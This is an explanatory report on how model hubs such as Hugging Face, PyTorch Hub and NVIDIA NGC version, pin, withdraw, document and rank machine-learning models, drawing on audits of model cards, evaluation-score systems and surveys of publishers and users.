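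To help people reproduce the model, the version history tab lists the version of the container in which the publisher trained it, the graphics processors used and other training settings, and links to the full training recipe on GitHub. The container version is especially useful because it identifies a set of software, including libraries that a publisher might not think to list. The config.json file in a Hugging Face repository contains much less information about training.

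NVIDIA measures the credentials for its own models itself. They are most useful for comparing versions of one model, because the dataset and test are likely to be the same. Throughput figures apply only to the processor the publisher tested. Companies with a private registry can choose which figures to show, such as images per second for a vision model or sentences per second for a language model.

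### NIM

To use a model in its products, a company needs software that keeps the model in memory and answers requests from other programs. With an ordinary NGC model, the company chooses and sets up this software itself. NVIDIA NIM (originally short for NVIDIA Inference Microservices) supplies the software together with the model.

Each NIM is a container for a particular model or family of models, with a serving program, such as vLLM, and settings that NVIDIA has tuned for its own processors. When a customer first starts the container, it usually downloads a version of the weights that suits the machine's graphics processor. Other programs can then send it requests over the network, much as they would to a hosted API, but the model and the prompts stay on the customer's hardware. NVIDIA also runs NIMs on its own servers, which customers can use without downloading anything.

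With NIM, customers don't have to find compatible versions of the model, the serving program and the libraries beneath it, but they depend more on NVIDIA for updates and processors. NVIDIA scans NIM containers for known vulnerabilities every week, and public containers in general every 30 days. These scans check for problems such as outdated software packages and leaked cryptographic keys, but don't assess how the model behaves.

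### Support and comparison with Hugging Face

NVIDIA signs the models it publishes on NGC, and its paid subscription includes a support agreement. According to NVIDIA's reference page, NGC's command-line client can filter some items by release type, such as beta, production or long-term support. Customers can use this filter to avoid building products on software that NVIDIA still considers experimental. The subscription doesn't cover everything in the catalogue, and users of some third-party applications have to get a licence key from the vendor.

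| | Hugging Face | PyTorch Hub | NGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Anyone with an account | Anyone with a public GitHub repository | NVIDIA and selected software vendors; customers can publish in their own private registries |
| Where the files are | Hugging Face's storage | Code on GitHub; weights on GitHub or at another web address | NVIDIA's registry |
| What a name points to | A repository, by default the latest commit on "main" | A function in a branch or tag of a GitHub repository | A model, with a version after the colon |
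| Who reviews entries | Nobody before publication | PyTorch's maintainers for the website's list; nobody for other repositories | NVIDIA |
| Support promised | None for free public models | None | Support agreements for subscribers, covering part of the catalogue |

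## How are model versions named, fixed and withdrawn?

The same model name can lead to different files, depending on the hub and when the model is loaded. On Hugging Face, a name alone refers to the latest commit on "main", whereas PyTorch Hub keeps using the user's cached copy. NGC addresses include a version label, but unlike a hash, the label can't be used to verify that the files are unchanged.

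For most models on Hugging Face, the "main" branch rarely changes. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of models had fewer than five commits. The median gap between commits was 27 minutes, so many publishers probably upload everything in one sitting and never update it. Popular models can have many more commits. The language model BLOOM had 108 and ChatGLM-6B had 95. Some commits only correct the model card, but others affect how the model runs. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose history includes changes to the tokenizer and to config.json.

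### One call with three revisions

According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a revision can be any identifier that Git allows. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* illustrates this with a small repository called lysandre/arxiv-nlp, which also works for comparing three versions of the loading call:

```
AutoModel.from_pretrained("lysandre/arxiv-nlp")

AutoModel.from_pretrained("lysandre/arxiv-nlp", revision="v1.0")

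AutoModel.from_pretrained("lysandre/arxiv-nlp",
    revision="877b84a8f93f2d619faa2a6e514a32beef88ab0a")
```

If a user's code does not specify a revision, the weights, the settings and any code in the repository can all change. The publisher may have improved the model, or someone may have taken over the publisher's account. In both cases the user's own code stays the same, so its history does not show why the program now behaves differently.

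The second call asks for a tag, a label that the publisher has attached to one commit. A tag normally stays on the same commit, but Git lets the publisher delete it and attach the same label to another, so the user has to trust the publisher not to do this. Most publishers don't offer tags. Of about 380,000 models that Castaño and colleagues examined in data from November 2023, just over 550 (about 0.14%) had any. Some of those tags only marked a point in training, such as "global_step200".

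The third call uses a full commit hash, so the files it loads can't change. Git computes the hash from the contents of the commit, including the pointers to large files, so altering a single weight would change the pointer and therefore the hash. The files can still disappear, and a newer version of transformers may process them slightly differently. Hugging Face's download function requires all 40 characters of the hash, whereas Git users can often use just the first seven.

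A user can load a change that the publisher has not accepted. The revision "refs/pr/3", for example, refers to pull request 3. This is useful for testing a proposed correction, but the files may come from a stranger.

### Fixing the code and the other parts

One commit hash may not cover everything that a program loads. A model's custom Python code can be in a different repository from its weights. In that case, even if the user specifies a hash for the weights, the program still loads the code from the other repository's "main" branch. Transformers and vLLM each have a second setting, the code revision, to specify the version of the code.

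vLLM versions before 0.22.0 could load the wrong files even when someone used both settings, according to OSV's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-47155*. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48537 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026) lists seven places where vLLM dropped the user's choice of revision. The clearest example is Kimi-Audio, a speech model that keeps a copy of the Whisper speech recogniser in a subfolder. If an operator specified a commit, vLLM took the main weights from it but took Whisper's weights and configuration from the default branch. vLLM also ignored the revision when a user asked for a single GGUF file by name. The advisory doesn't report any real attack, but a company could have reviewed one commit, recorded its hash and then served files that nobody had reviewed.

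A stricter method is to check the files themselves. *ASCENT* (2026), a paper about language models and long texts, gives a commit hash for every model in its experiments. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers also recorded four shards totalling 15,231,271,888 bytes. Their program recomputes each shard's SHA-256 hash before loading and stops if one doesn't match. This also detects a file damaged on the researchers' disk, which a commit hash in the loading call might miss.

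On PyTorch Hub, a tag may fix only the code. For image models from PyTorch's own torchvision library, the user can also name the weights, as in the example that PyTorch gives:

```
torch.hub.load("pytorch/vision", "resnet50", weights="ResNet50_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V1")
```

In torchvision, "ResNet50_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V1" identifies one particular set of weights for ResNet-50, while "ResNet50_Weights.DEFAULT" refers to the best set that torchvision currently offers. The weights that "DEFAULT" selects can therefore change between torchvision releases.

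### How often developers fix a revision

Few developers fix a revision, though estimates vary with what the researchers counted. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 GitHub applications that use models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub and have at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). In *Silent Injection*, Luke Hinds and Fabian Kammel searched popular GitHub repositories for code that uses Hugging Face's libraries. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) looked at programs that use language models, including hosted models.

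| | Sample | What counts as fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Software Dependencies 2.0* | 401 applications, February 2024 | A revision on Hugging Face or a version tag on PyTorch Hub | 47 fixed a version (12%) |
| Hinds and Kammel | 1,668 repositories, undated | A full commit hash | 2 safe, 48 partially safe, 1,618 unsafe |
| Mahmoudi and colleagues | 200 programs | A name that always means the same model | 72 used a moving name (36%) |

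The 12% is a lenient count because it includes tags that a publisher could move. Hinds and Kammel count a tag as unsafe, and they also check tokenizers, datasets and single files, so a project can fail their test in many ways. Their definition suits someone worried about attackers, but a tag from a careful publisher is usually enough for someone who only wants to repeat earlier results.

The 36% isn't comparable, even though it looks much better, because companies that sell hosted models often provide dated names that are easy to type and remember, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Mahmoudi and colleagues found that their tool was right in 22 of the 23 detections they checked by hand, but they didn't estimate how many cases it missed, so the true share is probably above 36%.

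The numbers may be low partly because programmers copy examples, and the introductory example in Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* has no revision. Users who fix a revision also stop receiving corrections, such as a repaired chat template. Users of ordinary packages face the same choice, but they have lock files, which record the exact version of every package, and tools that propose updates. Models have no widely used equivalent. Of the 401 applications, 236 mentioned models only in their source code, and the researchers found no model versions in any configuration file or documentation.

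Hinds and Kammel wrote a check for Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security problems. The check warns developers about Hugging Face downloads that lack a fixed revision.

### Why semantic versioning fits models badly

Many software libraries use semantic versioning, in which a version number has three parts, as in 2.4.1. Maintainers raise the first part (major) when a change may break other people's programs, the second (minor) when they add compatible features, and the third (patch) when they fix a bug. A developer using 2.4.1 can therefore move to 2.4.2 with little thought, but should read the release notes before moving to 3.0.0.

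The convention depends on an interface, meaning the functions that other programs call and what they can expect back. A retrained model can keep its interface exactly and still behave differently. Suppose that a shop uses a model to sort customer reviews into positive and negative, and that the model is right 90% of the time. The publisher replaces it with a retrained version that is also right 90% of the time. If both versions are wrong about the same reviews, the shop notices nothing. If they are wrong about entirely different reviews, they disagree on:

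10% + 10% = 20% of all reviews

One review in five would get a different label, although no program would crash and the accuracy on the model card would stay the same.

Embedding models, an even harder case, turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search for similar texts. Lists from an old version and a retrained one generally can't be compared, even if they have the same length, so a search engine that switches versions has to process its whole collection again. Retraining is therefore a major change by the usual definition, although the interface is identical.

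Part of the convention would still be useful, because version numbers could distinguish a new tokenizer vocabulary or output format, which can break programs that use the model, from a corrected model card, which can't. Whether a change to the weights is "breaking" depends on what each user does with the model, which the publisher doesn't know. Users could see from a version number that the weights have changed, but they would have to run their own tests to find out whether the change matters.

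### Version numbers in model names

Hugging Face has no official system for numbering versions, so publishers put version numbers in the repository's name, along with other details. For example, the name cross-encoder/ms-marco-MiniLM-L-6-v2 contains the owner, the training dataset (MS MARCO), the design (MiniLM), the number of layers and the version.

Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models that were online in March 2024. They included only models with an identifiable base model and at least 1 million weights, and excluded gated models that needed manual approval. They read 384 names by hand, each from a different owner, and sorted the parts of each name into 12 kinds, such as size, language and dataset. The names combined these parts in 148 ways. The most common, at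 18%, was an invented name with no other information.

A script searched all 52,227 names for a "v" followed by a number and found 3,471 matches (6.64%). About two thirds of these had a whole number, such as v2, and the rest had a decimal, such as v1.2. The script would miss a name like ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1, so the true share of versioned names is somewhat higher.

The same repositories recorded 524,419 changes to weights files. Ajibode and colleagues suggest that each could be an unannounced version. That count is an upper limit at best, because one update to a model split into four shards can count as four changes, and some training programs automatically commit unfinished weights.

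They also tested whether major versions (v1 to v2) differ from minor ones (v1.1 to v1.2) as software developers would expect. Major versions averaged 31 changes and minor versions 10. But when the researchers grouped the changes into nine categories, they found no statistically significant difference between the two, and concluded that publishers often choose version numbers arbitrarily. That conclusion may be too strong, because the averages point in the expected direction and a test with too few examples can miss a real difference. The finding that version numbers are rare is much firmer.

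Users would like more informative names. In *I see models being a whole other thing*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023) surveyed 108 Hugging Face users and found that the names they preferred differed from the names in use. According to Ajibode and colleagues, the preferred names gave a model's design, size and task. Jiang and Kim's team also built DARA, a tool that flags misleading names by identifying a model's type from its architecture alone. It identified the type with 94% accuracy. Such a tool could catch a model wrongly named "BERT", but it couldn't tell v1 from v2 if only the weights had changed.

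### How software projects change their models

Publishers often put a new version in a new repository, so users have to edit their code to move to it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often software projects change the models they use. It compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 active, regularly released open-source Python projects, and also counted changes to software libraries in the same releases.

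| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with a change | 406 (14.4%) | 1,073 (38.1%) |
| Individual changes | 1,426 | 14,413 |
| Additions | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements of one by another | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | Not measured | 38.9% |

The missing figure is important. If a project loads a model from "main", the model can change without any edit to the project's code, and a comparison of releases can't detect it. The results therefore show how often developers choose different models, which is less often than the models themselves may change. Without version updates, the libraries still had 8,805 changes, about six times as many as the models. (Projects usually depend on far more libraries than models, so this doesn't mean that any one model changes less often than any one library.)

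Developers mostly add models and seldom remove them. Among release lines that gained models, the median line doubled its count. Some of the additions are new code that loads a model already in use.

Banyongrakkul and colleagues also looked for explanations in commit messages, release notes and similar texts. Developers had documented 38% of the model changes, compared with 67% in a sample of library changes. They gave a reason for 328 of the model changes: in 120 cases they wanted a new function, and in 107 they needed a model for testing or evaluation. Only 39 were responses to events outside the project, such as a discontinued model or new terms of use. One developer switched models because the old one required users to have an account and accept a licence.

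A project that never removes its old models continues to depend on their repositories staying online.

### Renaming, deprecation and deletion

The owner of a Hugging Face repository can rename it, and the old address redirects to the new one. For example, code that loads "bert-base-uncased" still works, although the model is now at google-bert/bert-base-uncased. Redirects are less dependable if an account disappears and someone else registers its name.

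Owners can add a banner naming the successor to an old model's page. This helps people choosing a model on the website, but it doesn't affect programs that already load the old model, because they never open that page.

Deleting a Hugging Face repository breaks every link to it, including those with a commit hash. PyPI has a milder option called yanking. When a maintainer yanks a faulty release, installers skip it unless a project specifies that exact version, so new users avoid the fault and existing projects continue to work. Hugging Face has no equivalent for a single commit.

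On PyTorch Hub, only the publisher can delete the code and weights. PyTorch's maintainers can remove a model from the website's list, but torch.hub.load can still fetch it.

### Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

In August 2024 the New York company Runway deleted its repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator from 2022. Stanford researchers had found child abuse images in LAION, a dataset used to train the model, and one of them, David Thiel, had called for models that could still produce such images to be withdrawn. Runway instead described the removal as a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

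Hugging Face had earlier reported, in the discussion *Legal issue(s)* on the model's page, that Stability AI had asked for the repository to be removed as a leak of intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the repository as disputed and invited both companies to comment in public. Stability AI then withdrew the request.

After the deletion in 2024, programs that loaded the model from Runway's address got an error. About a year later, the user aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, took the error for a licence problem and asked for access. Another user explained that the repository no longer existed and recommended a copy.

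A community account called stable-diffusion-v1-5 had uploaded that copy by early September 2024. In November 2025, the account's Hugging Face page showed 2.36 million downloads for the copy and 476,000 for a related model that fills in missing parts of images. Hugging Face's listings normally count only the last 30 days. Other copies exist, including one that ZXC172 describes in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* as an "archival re-upload", which was still online in July 2026.

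The deletion broke many programs, though it did let Runway stop maintaining an old model, if that was the aim. It did not work as a way to take a harmful model out of circulation, because anyone could get the same weights from another address within days or weeks.

### The lack of a recall mechanism

Neither Runway nor Hugging Face had a standard way to tell existing users that the model was gone, or why. Software has security advisories for this. The record of the vLLM fault, for example, lists the affected versions and the first corrected one, which security tools can compare with the packages on a computer. Models have no comparable system in general use, and without version numbers it would be hard for a notice to identify the affected copies. A notice could list file hashes instead, but these would not match quantised or fine-tuned copies.

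Publishers of gated models can see who has requested access. Users can download other public models without an account, so the publishers of those models may not know whom to contact.

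## What do model cards and published evaluation results tell a user?

Most users of a public model never speak to its publisher, so they have to judge the model by what the publisher has written about it. On Hugging Face, this information is in the model card and in a newer kind of file that holds test scores. Publishers write most of it, and Hugging Face checks little of it.

### The model card

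In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany every trained model and describe its intended uses, test results and limits. They also asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to nutrition labels on food and datasheets for electronic parts. Mitchell later joined Hugging Face, which uses model cards throughout its site.

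A Hugging Face card has free text for people to read and a header for software. The header of a model that sorts English film reviews into positive and negative might look like this:

```
---
license: apache-2.0
language:
  - en
pipeline_tag: text-classification
library_name: transformers
datasets:
  - stanfordnlp/imdb
base_model: google-bert/bert-base-uncased
---
```

The "pipeline_tag" field in a model card's header gives the model's task. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the website uses the header to display the licence, link to the dataset and base model, and let people filter models by task. It also detects whether the model is a fine-tuned, quantised or merged version of its base model, or an adapter (a small set of extra weights), though the publisher can correct this.

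The documentation lists no required fields. The website's editing form accepts only valid task names, and many libraries fill in part of the header automatically when they upload a model. These features help with the format, but the documentation describes no check that the entries are true. A publisher can name the wrong licence or base model by mistake.

Hugging Face recommends that the text of a model card describe the model's uses, training, test results, limitations and biases. A button on the site inserts a template with placeholders for these sections, which the publisher can fill in, delete or leave unchanged.

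NVIDIA's extended format, Model Card++, adds separate sections on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. These sections contain set questions, so a reader can at least see which ones NVIDIA answered with "none" or "not applicable". On an ordinary Hugging Face card, a missing section could mean that the publisher found no problems, ran no tests or forgot to write it.

### How publishers attach evaluation results

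Publishers originally put test scores in a "model-index" block in the model card's header. The block names the task, dataset, metric and score, and can also name a source. Hugging Face's example lists Yi-34B, a language model, with a score of 64.59 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and names a leaderboard as the source. But a publisher could enter any number and the site would display it.

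On 4 February 2026, Hugging Face introduced a replacement called Community Evals. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) complains that model cards, papers and evaluation sites often report different scores for the same model. Under the new system, each score goes into a small file in the model's repository, in a folder called ".eval_results". This one is adapted from Hugging Face's release checklist and records a result on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

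```
- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa
    task_id: diamond
  value: 76.1
  date: "2026-03-19"
  notes: "no-tools"
```

Only the dataset, task and value are required. Hugging Face must have approved the dataset as a benchmark, and the task must match one the benchmark's maintainers have defined. The unit is less clear, because Hugging Face's checklist uses 76.1 for a GPQA score, presumably a percentage, while its main page on the format uses 0.412, presumably a fraction.

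Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* gives several groups some control over the scores:

| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| The model's publisher | Add scores, hide them, and close other people's submissions |
| Any other user | Submit a score as a pull request, which appears on the model's page straight away with a "community" label |
| The benchmark's maintainers | Hide a model from their leaderboard, which also removes that benchmark's results from the model's public page |
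| Hugging Face | Decide which datasets count as benchmarks |

Publishers can therefore remove an unflattering score that someone else submitted. Readers can normally still find it in the pull request and its discussion, which stay in the repository's records, but most look only at the model's page.

A score gets a "verified" badge if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect AI, an open-source testing program. The result file then contains a cryptographic token as proof. The badge is good evidence that somebody ran the test and got that score. The model may still have seen the questions in training, and Hugging Face acknowledges that the new system won't stop developers from training on test sets. Under the published rule, scores from benchmarks that use other programs can't get the badge. One example in Hugging Face's documentation is a 2026 mathematics benchmark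 that uses a program called MathArena.

EvalEval, a coalition that collects evaluation data, uses "verified" differently from Hugging Face. It awards a checkmark to results submitted through an organisation's official Hugging Face account, according to its *Get a verified checkmark*. The checkmark confirms who supplied a result but doesn't require rerunning the test, so a company could get one for an exaggerated score that wouldn't earn Hugging Face's badge.

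Each benchmark's page collects scores from across Hugging Face into a leaderboard, including community scores that the publisher hasn't accepted. Programs can also download the rankings. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* lists a "verified" field for every entry, so analysts can exclude unverified scores. The leaderboards show only base models by default, so anyone comparing fine-tuned models has to change this setting.

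### How one model can get two scores

Hugging Face's staff used to run many of the tests themselves for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which opened in 2023 and had evaluated more than 7,500 models by 2024, according to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*. The leaderboard has since ended, but it provided one of the clearest examples of how much a score depends on the testing software.

In June 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower score on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's team ran it with three programs and published the results in a blog post, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*:

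| Testing program | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's original code | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| Stanford's HELM | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI's harness, used for the leaderboard | 48.8% | 52.7% |

The weights and questions were the same each time, but the prompts differed slightly. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before each question, and the original code didn't. The programs also determined the model's answer differently. The original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM counted an answer as correct only if the right letter was the most likely of all possible next tokens. The harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

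LLaMA-65B scored almost 15 percentage points lower under the harness and Falcon-40B about 3 points lower, which reversed their order. If a user took one model's score from a paper and the other's from the leaderboard, the gap would have reflected differences between the testing programs as much as differences between the models.

Community Evals deals with this by having each benchmark's maintainers describe the test in a file called eval.yaml. The example for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, gives the instructions the model receives and names OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader. Reported results are supposed to follow this description, but only a verified badge shows that they did. For other scores, the reader depends on the optional notes and on links to the test logs.

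Users sometimes fail to reproduce a published score. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) sorted 662 discussion threads about 38 popular Hugging Face models by topic, and a thread could have several topics. Documentation and example code came up 72 times, and benchmark scores only 12 times. The paper reports difficulty reproducing results as a concern, but there are too few cases to show how common it is, and most users probably never try to reproduce a score.

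### What audits of model cards have found

The largest early audit covers October 2022. Liang and colleagues found cards in 32,111 of 74,970 repositories, or 43%, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Software then searched the cards for the usual sections:

| Section | All cards | The 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
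| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The researchers detected results in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards (0.154 × 0.269 ≈ 0.041). The true figure may be higher because publishers could also put scores elsewhere on the card. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 came from tools that trained the model and wrote part of the card automatically, which suggests that publishers are more likely to provide information when a tool fills it in for them.

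The 2022 figures are out of date because Hugging Face now has more than 40 times as many models. Three recent audits are more current, though each used a different sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an extraction tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each.

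| | Sample | Share of models or cards with each item |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards | Evaluation metrics over 90%, safety evaluation about 65%, bias about 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models | Any card 99.6%, licence 85.0%, safety-specific fields 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | Licence 73%, training datasets 39%, limitations 17%, safety risks 10% |

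The figures for safety range from 10% to 75%, partly because the studies sampled different models. Large companies publish many of the 500 most popular models and have staff to write the cards. The studies also used different methods. Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related words, so a card that warns only that the model "may generate harmful content" could count. Erfan and colleagues used a tool that looks for information it can put into separate fields, and it may miss a good discussion in the middle of a long text. The 10% figure therefore probably underestimates how many cards mention safety, and the 75% figure greatly overestimates how many report a safety test.

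The tool also gives each model a completeness score, which averaged 54 out of 100. This overstates how complete the cards are, because every model got 20 points for basic items such as a serial number, which the tool generates itself. The average was 19.5% on the part of the score that covers the model card's own content.

In *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024) also found that publishers disclose too little about all three subjects. They compared models' licences with those of the software projects that use the models, and found several possible violations. A missing or unclear licence can therefore cause problems for people who never read the model card.

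Popular models don't necessarily have better safety documentation. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms a card contained. The publisher mattered more. Meta and Google used many such terms, while Alibaba's Qwen used few. A study summarised in *Learning From the Best* (2026) did find better documentation among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the 1,000 least-downloaded. Both results can be true, because the second study compares well-known models with ones that hardly anybody uses.

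### Safety information for derived models

A derived model may need its own safety tests, because fine-tuning can, even unintentionally, make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The base model's results may then no longer apply.

Few publishers of derived models report anything about this. For *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing the safety of fine-tuned models, researchers collected 1,253 fine-tuned versions and adapters of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B. A keyword filter kept 521 of their cards, and a language model then answered four questions about each one:

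| Does the card document... | Cards | Share of all 1,253 |
|---|---|---|
| the training method? | 436 | 35% |
| the task? | 422 | 34% |
| the training dataset? | 148 | 12% |
| safety aims or measures? | 60 | 5% |

The language model used to judge the cards was fairly small, with 8 billion weights, and the filter may have dropped some useful cards. But a card could pass the safety question by stating an aim without giving test results, so the share with a safety evaluation is probably below 5%. Llama-3.2-1B is also only one base model, and people often use it for experiments they never expected anyone else to use.

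Documentation for base models also has gaps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) looked at models released in 2025 by ten leading open-model developers. Six of the ten had some documentation of how the developer filtered harmful material from the training data, though for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 this was no more than three sentences. The paper found that developers generally did not report testing whether fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, which is what someone planning to fine-tune the model would most need to know.

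### What publishers and users want from documentation

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted in April and May 2026, of 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face ("producers") and 95 who use them in software on GitHub ("consumers"). Only about 7% of the 697 producers and 5% of the 1,838 consumers invited responded. The researchers could invite only people with a public email address, and those who replied may care more about documentation than most.

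| | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| **Rated as critical when choosing a model** | | |
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Disclosure of the base model | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Benchmark results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Example code | 9.8% | 22.2% |
| **Named among the three main risks** | | |
| Performance below what the publisher claimed | 32.0% | 42.1% |
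| Hidden biases | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Problems with the training data | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Results that can't be reproduced | 28.0% | 25.3% |
| Incomplete or unclear documentation | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Licence violations | 14.0% | 23.2% |

Consumers worry more than producers about documentation and models that don't perform as advertised, while producers worry more about biases and training data. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, since 18.0% of producers, for example, is only nine people. Nearly half of producers rated documentation as critical when they choose models themselves, so they don't seem indifferent to it.

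Only 22% of survey respondents said that they fully document more than 80% of their models. Time was the main obstacle. 64% said that deadlines always or often get in the way, and 38% said the same of the technical complexity of recording everything. Commercial secrecy was a much less common reason, at 13%, though a survey that reached more large companies might have found more of it.

Producers and consumers also disagreed about where information belongs, by more than chance would explain for 16 of 20 kinds of information. Most producers (67.5%) put training settings in the README, whereas 42% of consumers expect them in a separate configuration file, which makes the training easier to repeat. Other differences may come from the survey's wording. For example, 65% of producers put evaluation results in the README and 37.7% of consumers look for them in the model card, but on Hugging Face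 these are the same file.

Consumers who can't find what they need search GitHub and discussion forums, test the model themselves or choose another one. Only 8.6% said choosing a model was hard, and 40% found it easy. Ajibode and colleagues attribute this to good workarounds. These figures could equally mean that many people choose a well-known model and don't look into it further.

Fewer than a third of producers, and fewer than a third of consumers, had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Producers most often blamed information scattered across sites (54.0%), while consumers most often blamed undocumented base models (45.3%). Both groups relied mostly on Hugging Face's tags and model cards to check which base model they were using. Only 24.0% of producers and 14.7% of consumers used technical checks such as inspecting the weights. When they learned of a bias or security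 flaw in a parent model, they more often tested their own model for it than systematically worked out which models were affected.

Producers said that standard names, compulsory semantic versioning and a diagram of each model's ancestry would help most. Consumers preferred a compulsory model card template, followed by a requirement to declare parent models and training dependencies, and then standard names. Both groups expected the most resistance to a compulsory standard for listing a model's components in machine-readable form (60.0% of producers and 34.7% of consumers). They also expected resistance to a rule requiring all versions of a model to share one repository, which would contradict Hugging Face's current advice.

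### Should some fields be compulsory?

*Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), which describes templates for Hugging Face's datasets and for a text-generation project, had already argued that large collections are well placed to require documentation with every submission. The recent evidence supports part of this argument. If deadlines are the main obstacle, developers will usually skip optional sections first. Judging by the 500 models in the January 2026 audit, users also cannot rely on popularity to improve safety documentation. One consumer in the survey called enforcement "a small step" because Hugging Face already has a card format.

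The main objection to compulsory fields is that publishers would fill them in without providing any information. Chae and colleagues, who want fuller safety documentation, discuss legal research on how compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that the readers of model cards are mostly developers, who have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers. But technical knowledge doesn't help a developer who finds only a standard disclaimer. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89% of the limitations sections on the 100 most popular models' cards. The tool that Erfan and colleagues used recorded a description for nearly every model but classed almost none of these descriptions as meaningful.

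The objection is much stronger for some fields than for others. Hugging Face could automatically reject a licence name that isn't on its list or a base model that doesn't exist on the site. A publisher could still enter the wrong one, but couldn't leave the field blank or use a placeholder. Hugging Face couldn't automatically check whether a paragraph about limitations is honest or complete. If publishers had to either link to a safety test result or state "not tested", they could do so in seconds, and users would no longer have to guess what a missing section means.

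A rule for every upload would also burden people who are only storing an experiment that hardly anyone else will download. Hugging Face could instead ask for the information once a model passes a certain number of downloads. In a study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took about 40 minutes. Over the next three weeks, downloads of those models rose moderately compared with 92 similar ones.

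## How do people find and choose models?

Publishers added an average of 2,199 models a day to Hugging Face during 2024 (González, Franch and Martínez-Fernández, 2026, *SEMODS*). Nobody can read that many model cards, so people rely on search filters, rankings and popularity figures to decide which ones to open.

### Search tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's models page lets users filter by task, number of weights, library, language, licence and the program they plan to run the model in, such as Ollama. In June 2026 the page listed 52 tasks. The filters depend on each model's metadata, so a good model with missing metadata can drop out of the results.

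Each entry in Hugging Face's model list shows the model's task, size, last update, downloads and likes. In one listing, for example, the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 22.7 million weights, 260 million downloads and about 4,790 likes.

Logged-in users can like a model with a click and use their likes as bookmarks. The trending order favours models that are getting attention now. In a data snapshot from July 2025, the newly released Kimi-K2-Instruct had the highest trending score, 479, and exactly 479 likes, but only 13,356 downloads. The score therefore seems to count mostly recent likes.

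Someone who has found one suitable model can look through the publisher's collections for related ones. People can also start with benchmark leaderboards. According to Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, Hugging Face connected its leaderboards to olmOCR-Bench, a test of how well models read real documents. A company with scanned invoices could start with that ranking.

The task filters are too broad for some purposes. A model that writes software tests and one that summarises code may both come under "text generation". González and colleagues listed 147 software-engineering tasks and searched the documentation of 1.5 million models for them. They labelled 1,346 models by hand to check a language model's judgement, then used the language model to reject irrelevant matches. Their catalogue has 3,427 models for 100 of the tasks. It can easily miss a useful model whose publisher wrote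 little or nothing about it.

### Curated lists

PyTorch Hub and NGC have so few models that users can browse by category, but PyTorch Hub's reviewed list leaves out most newer models. NVIDIA selects the models on NGC, so customers don't have to compare hundreds of near-identical uploads. The selection depends partly on which models NVIDIA wants to support on its own processors, so a model's absence from NGC is weak evidence of its quality.

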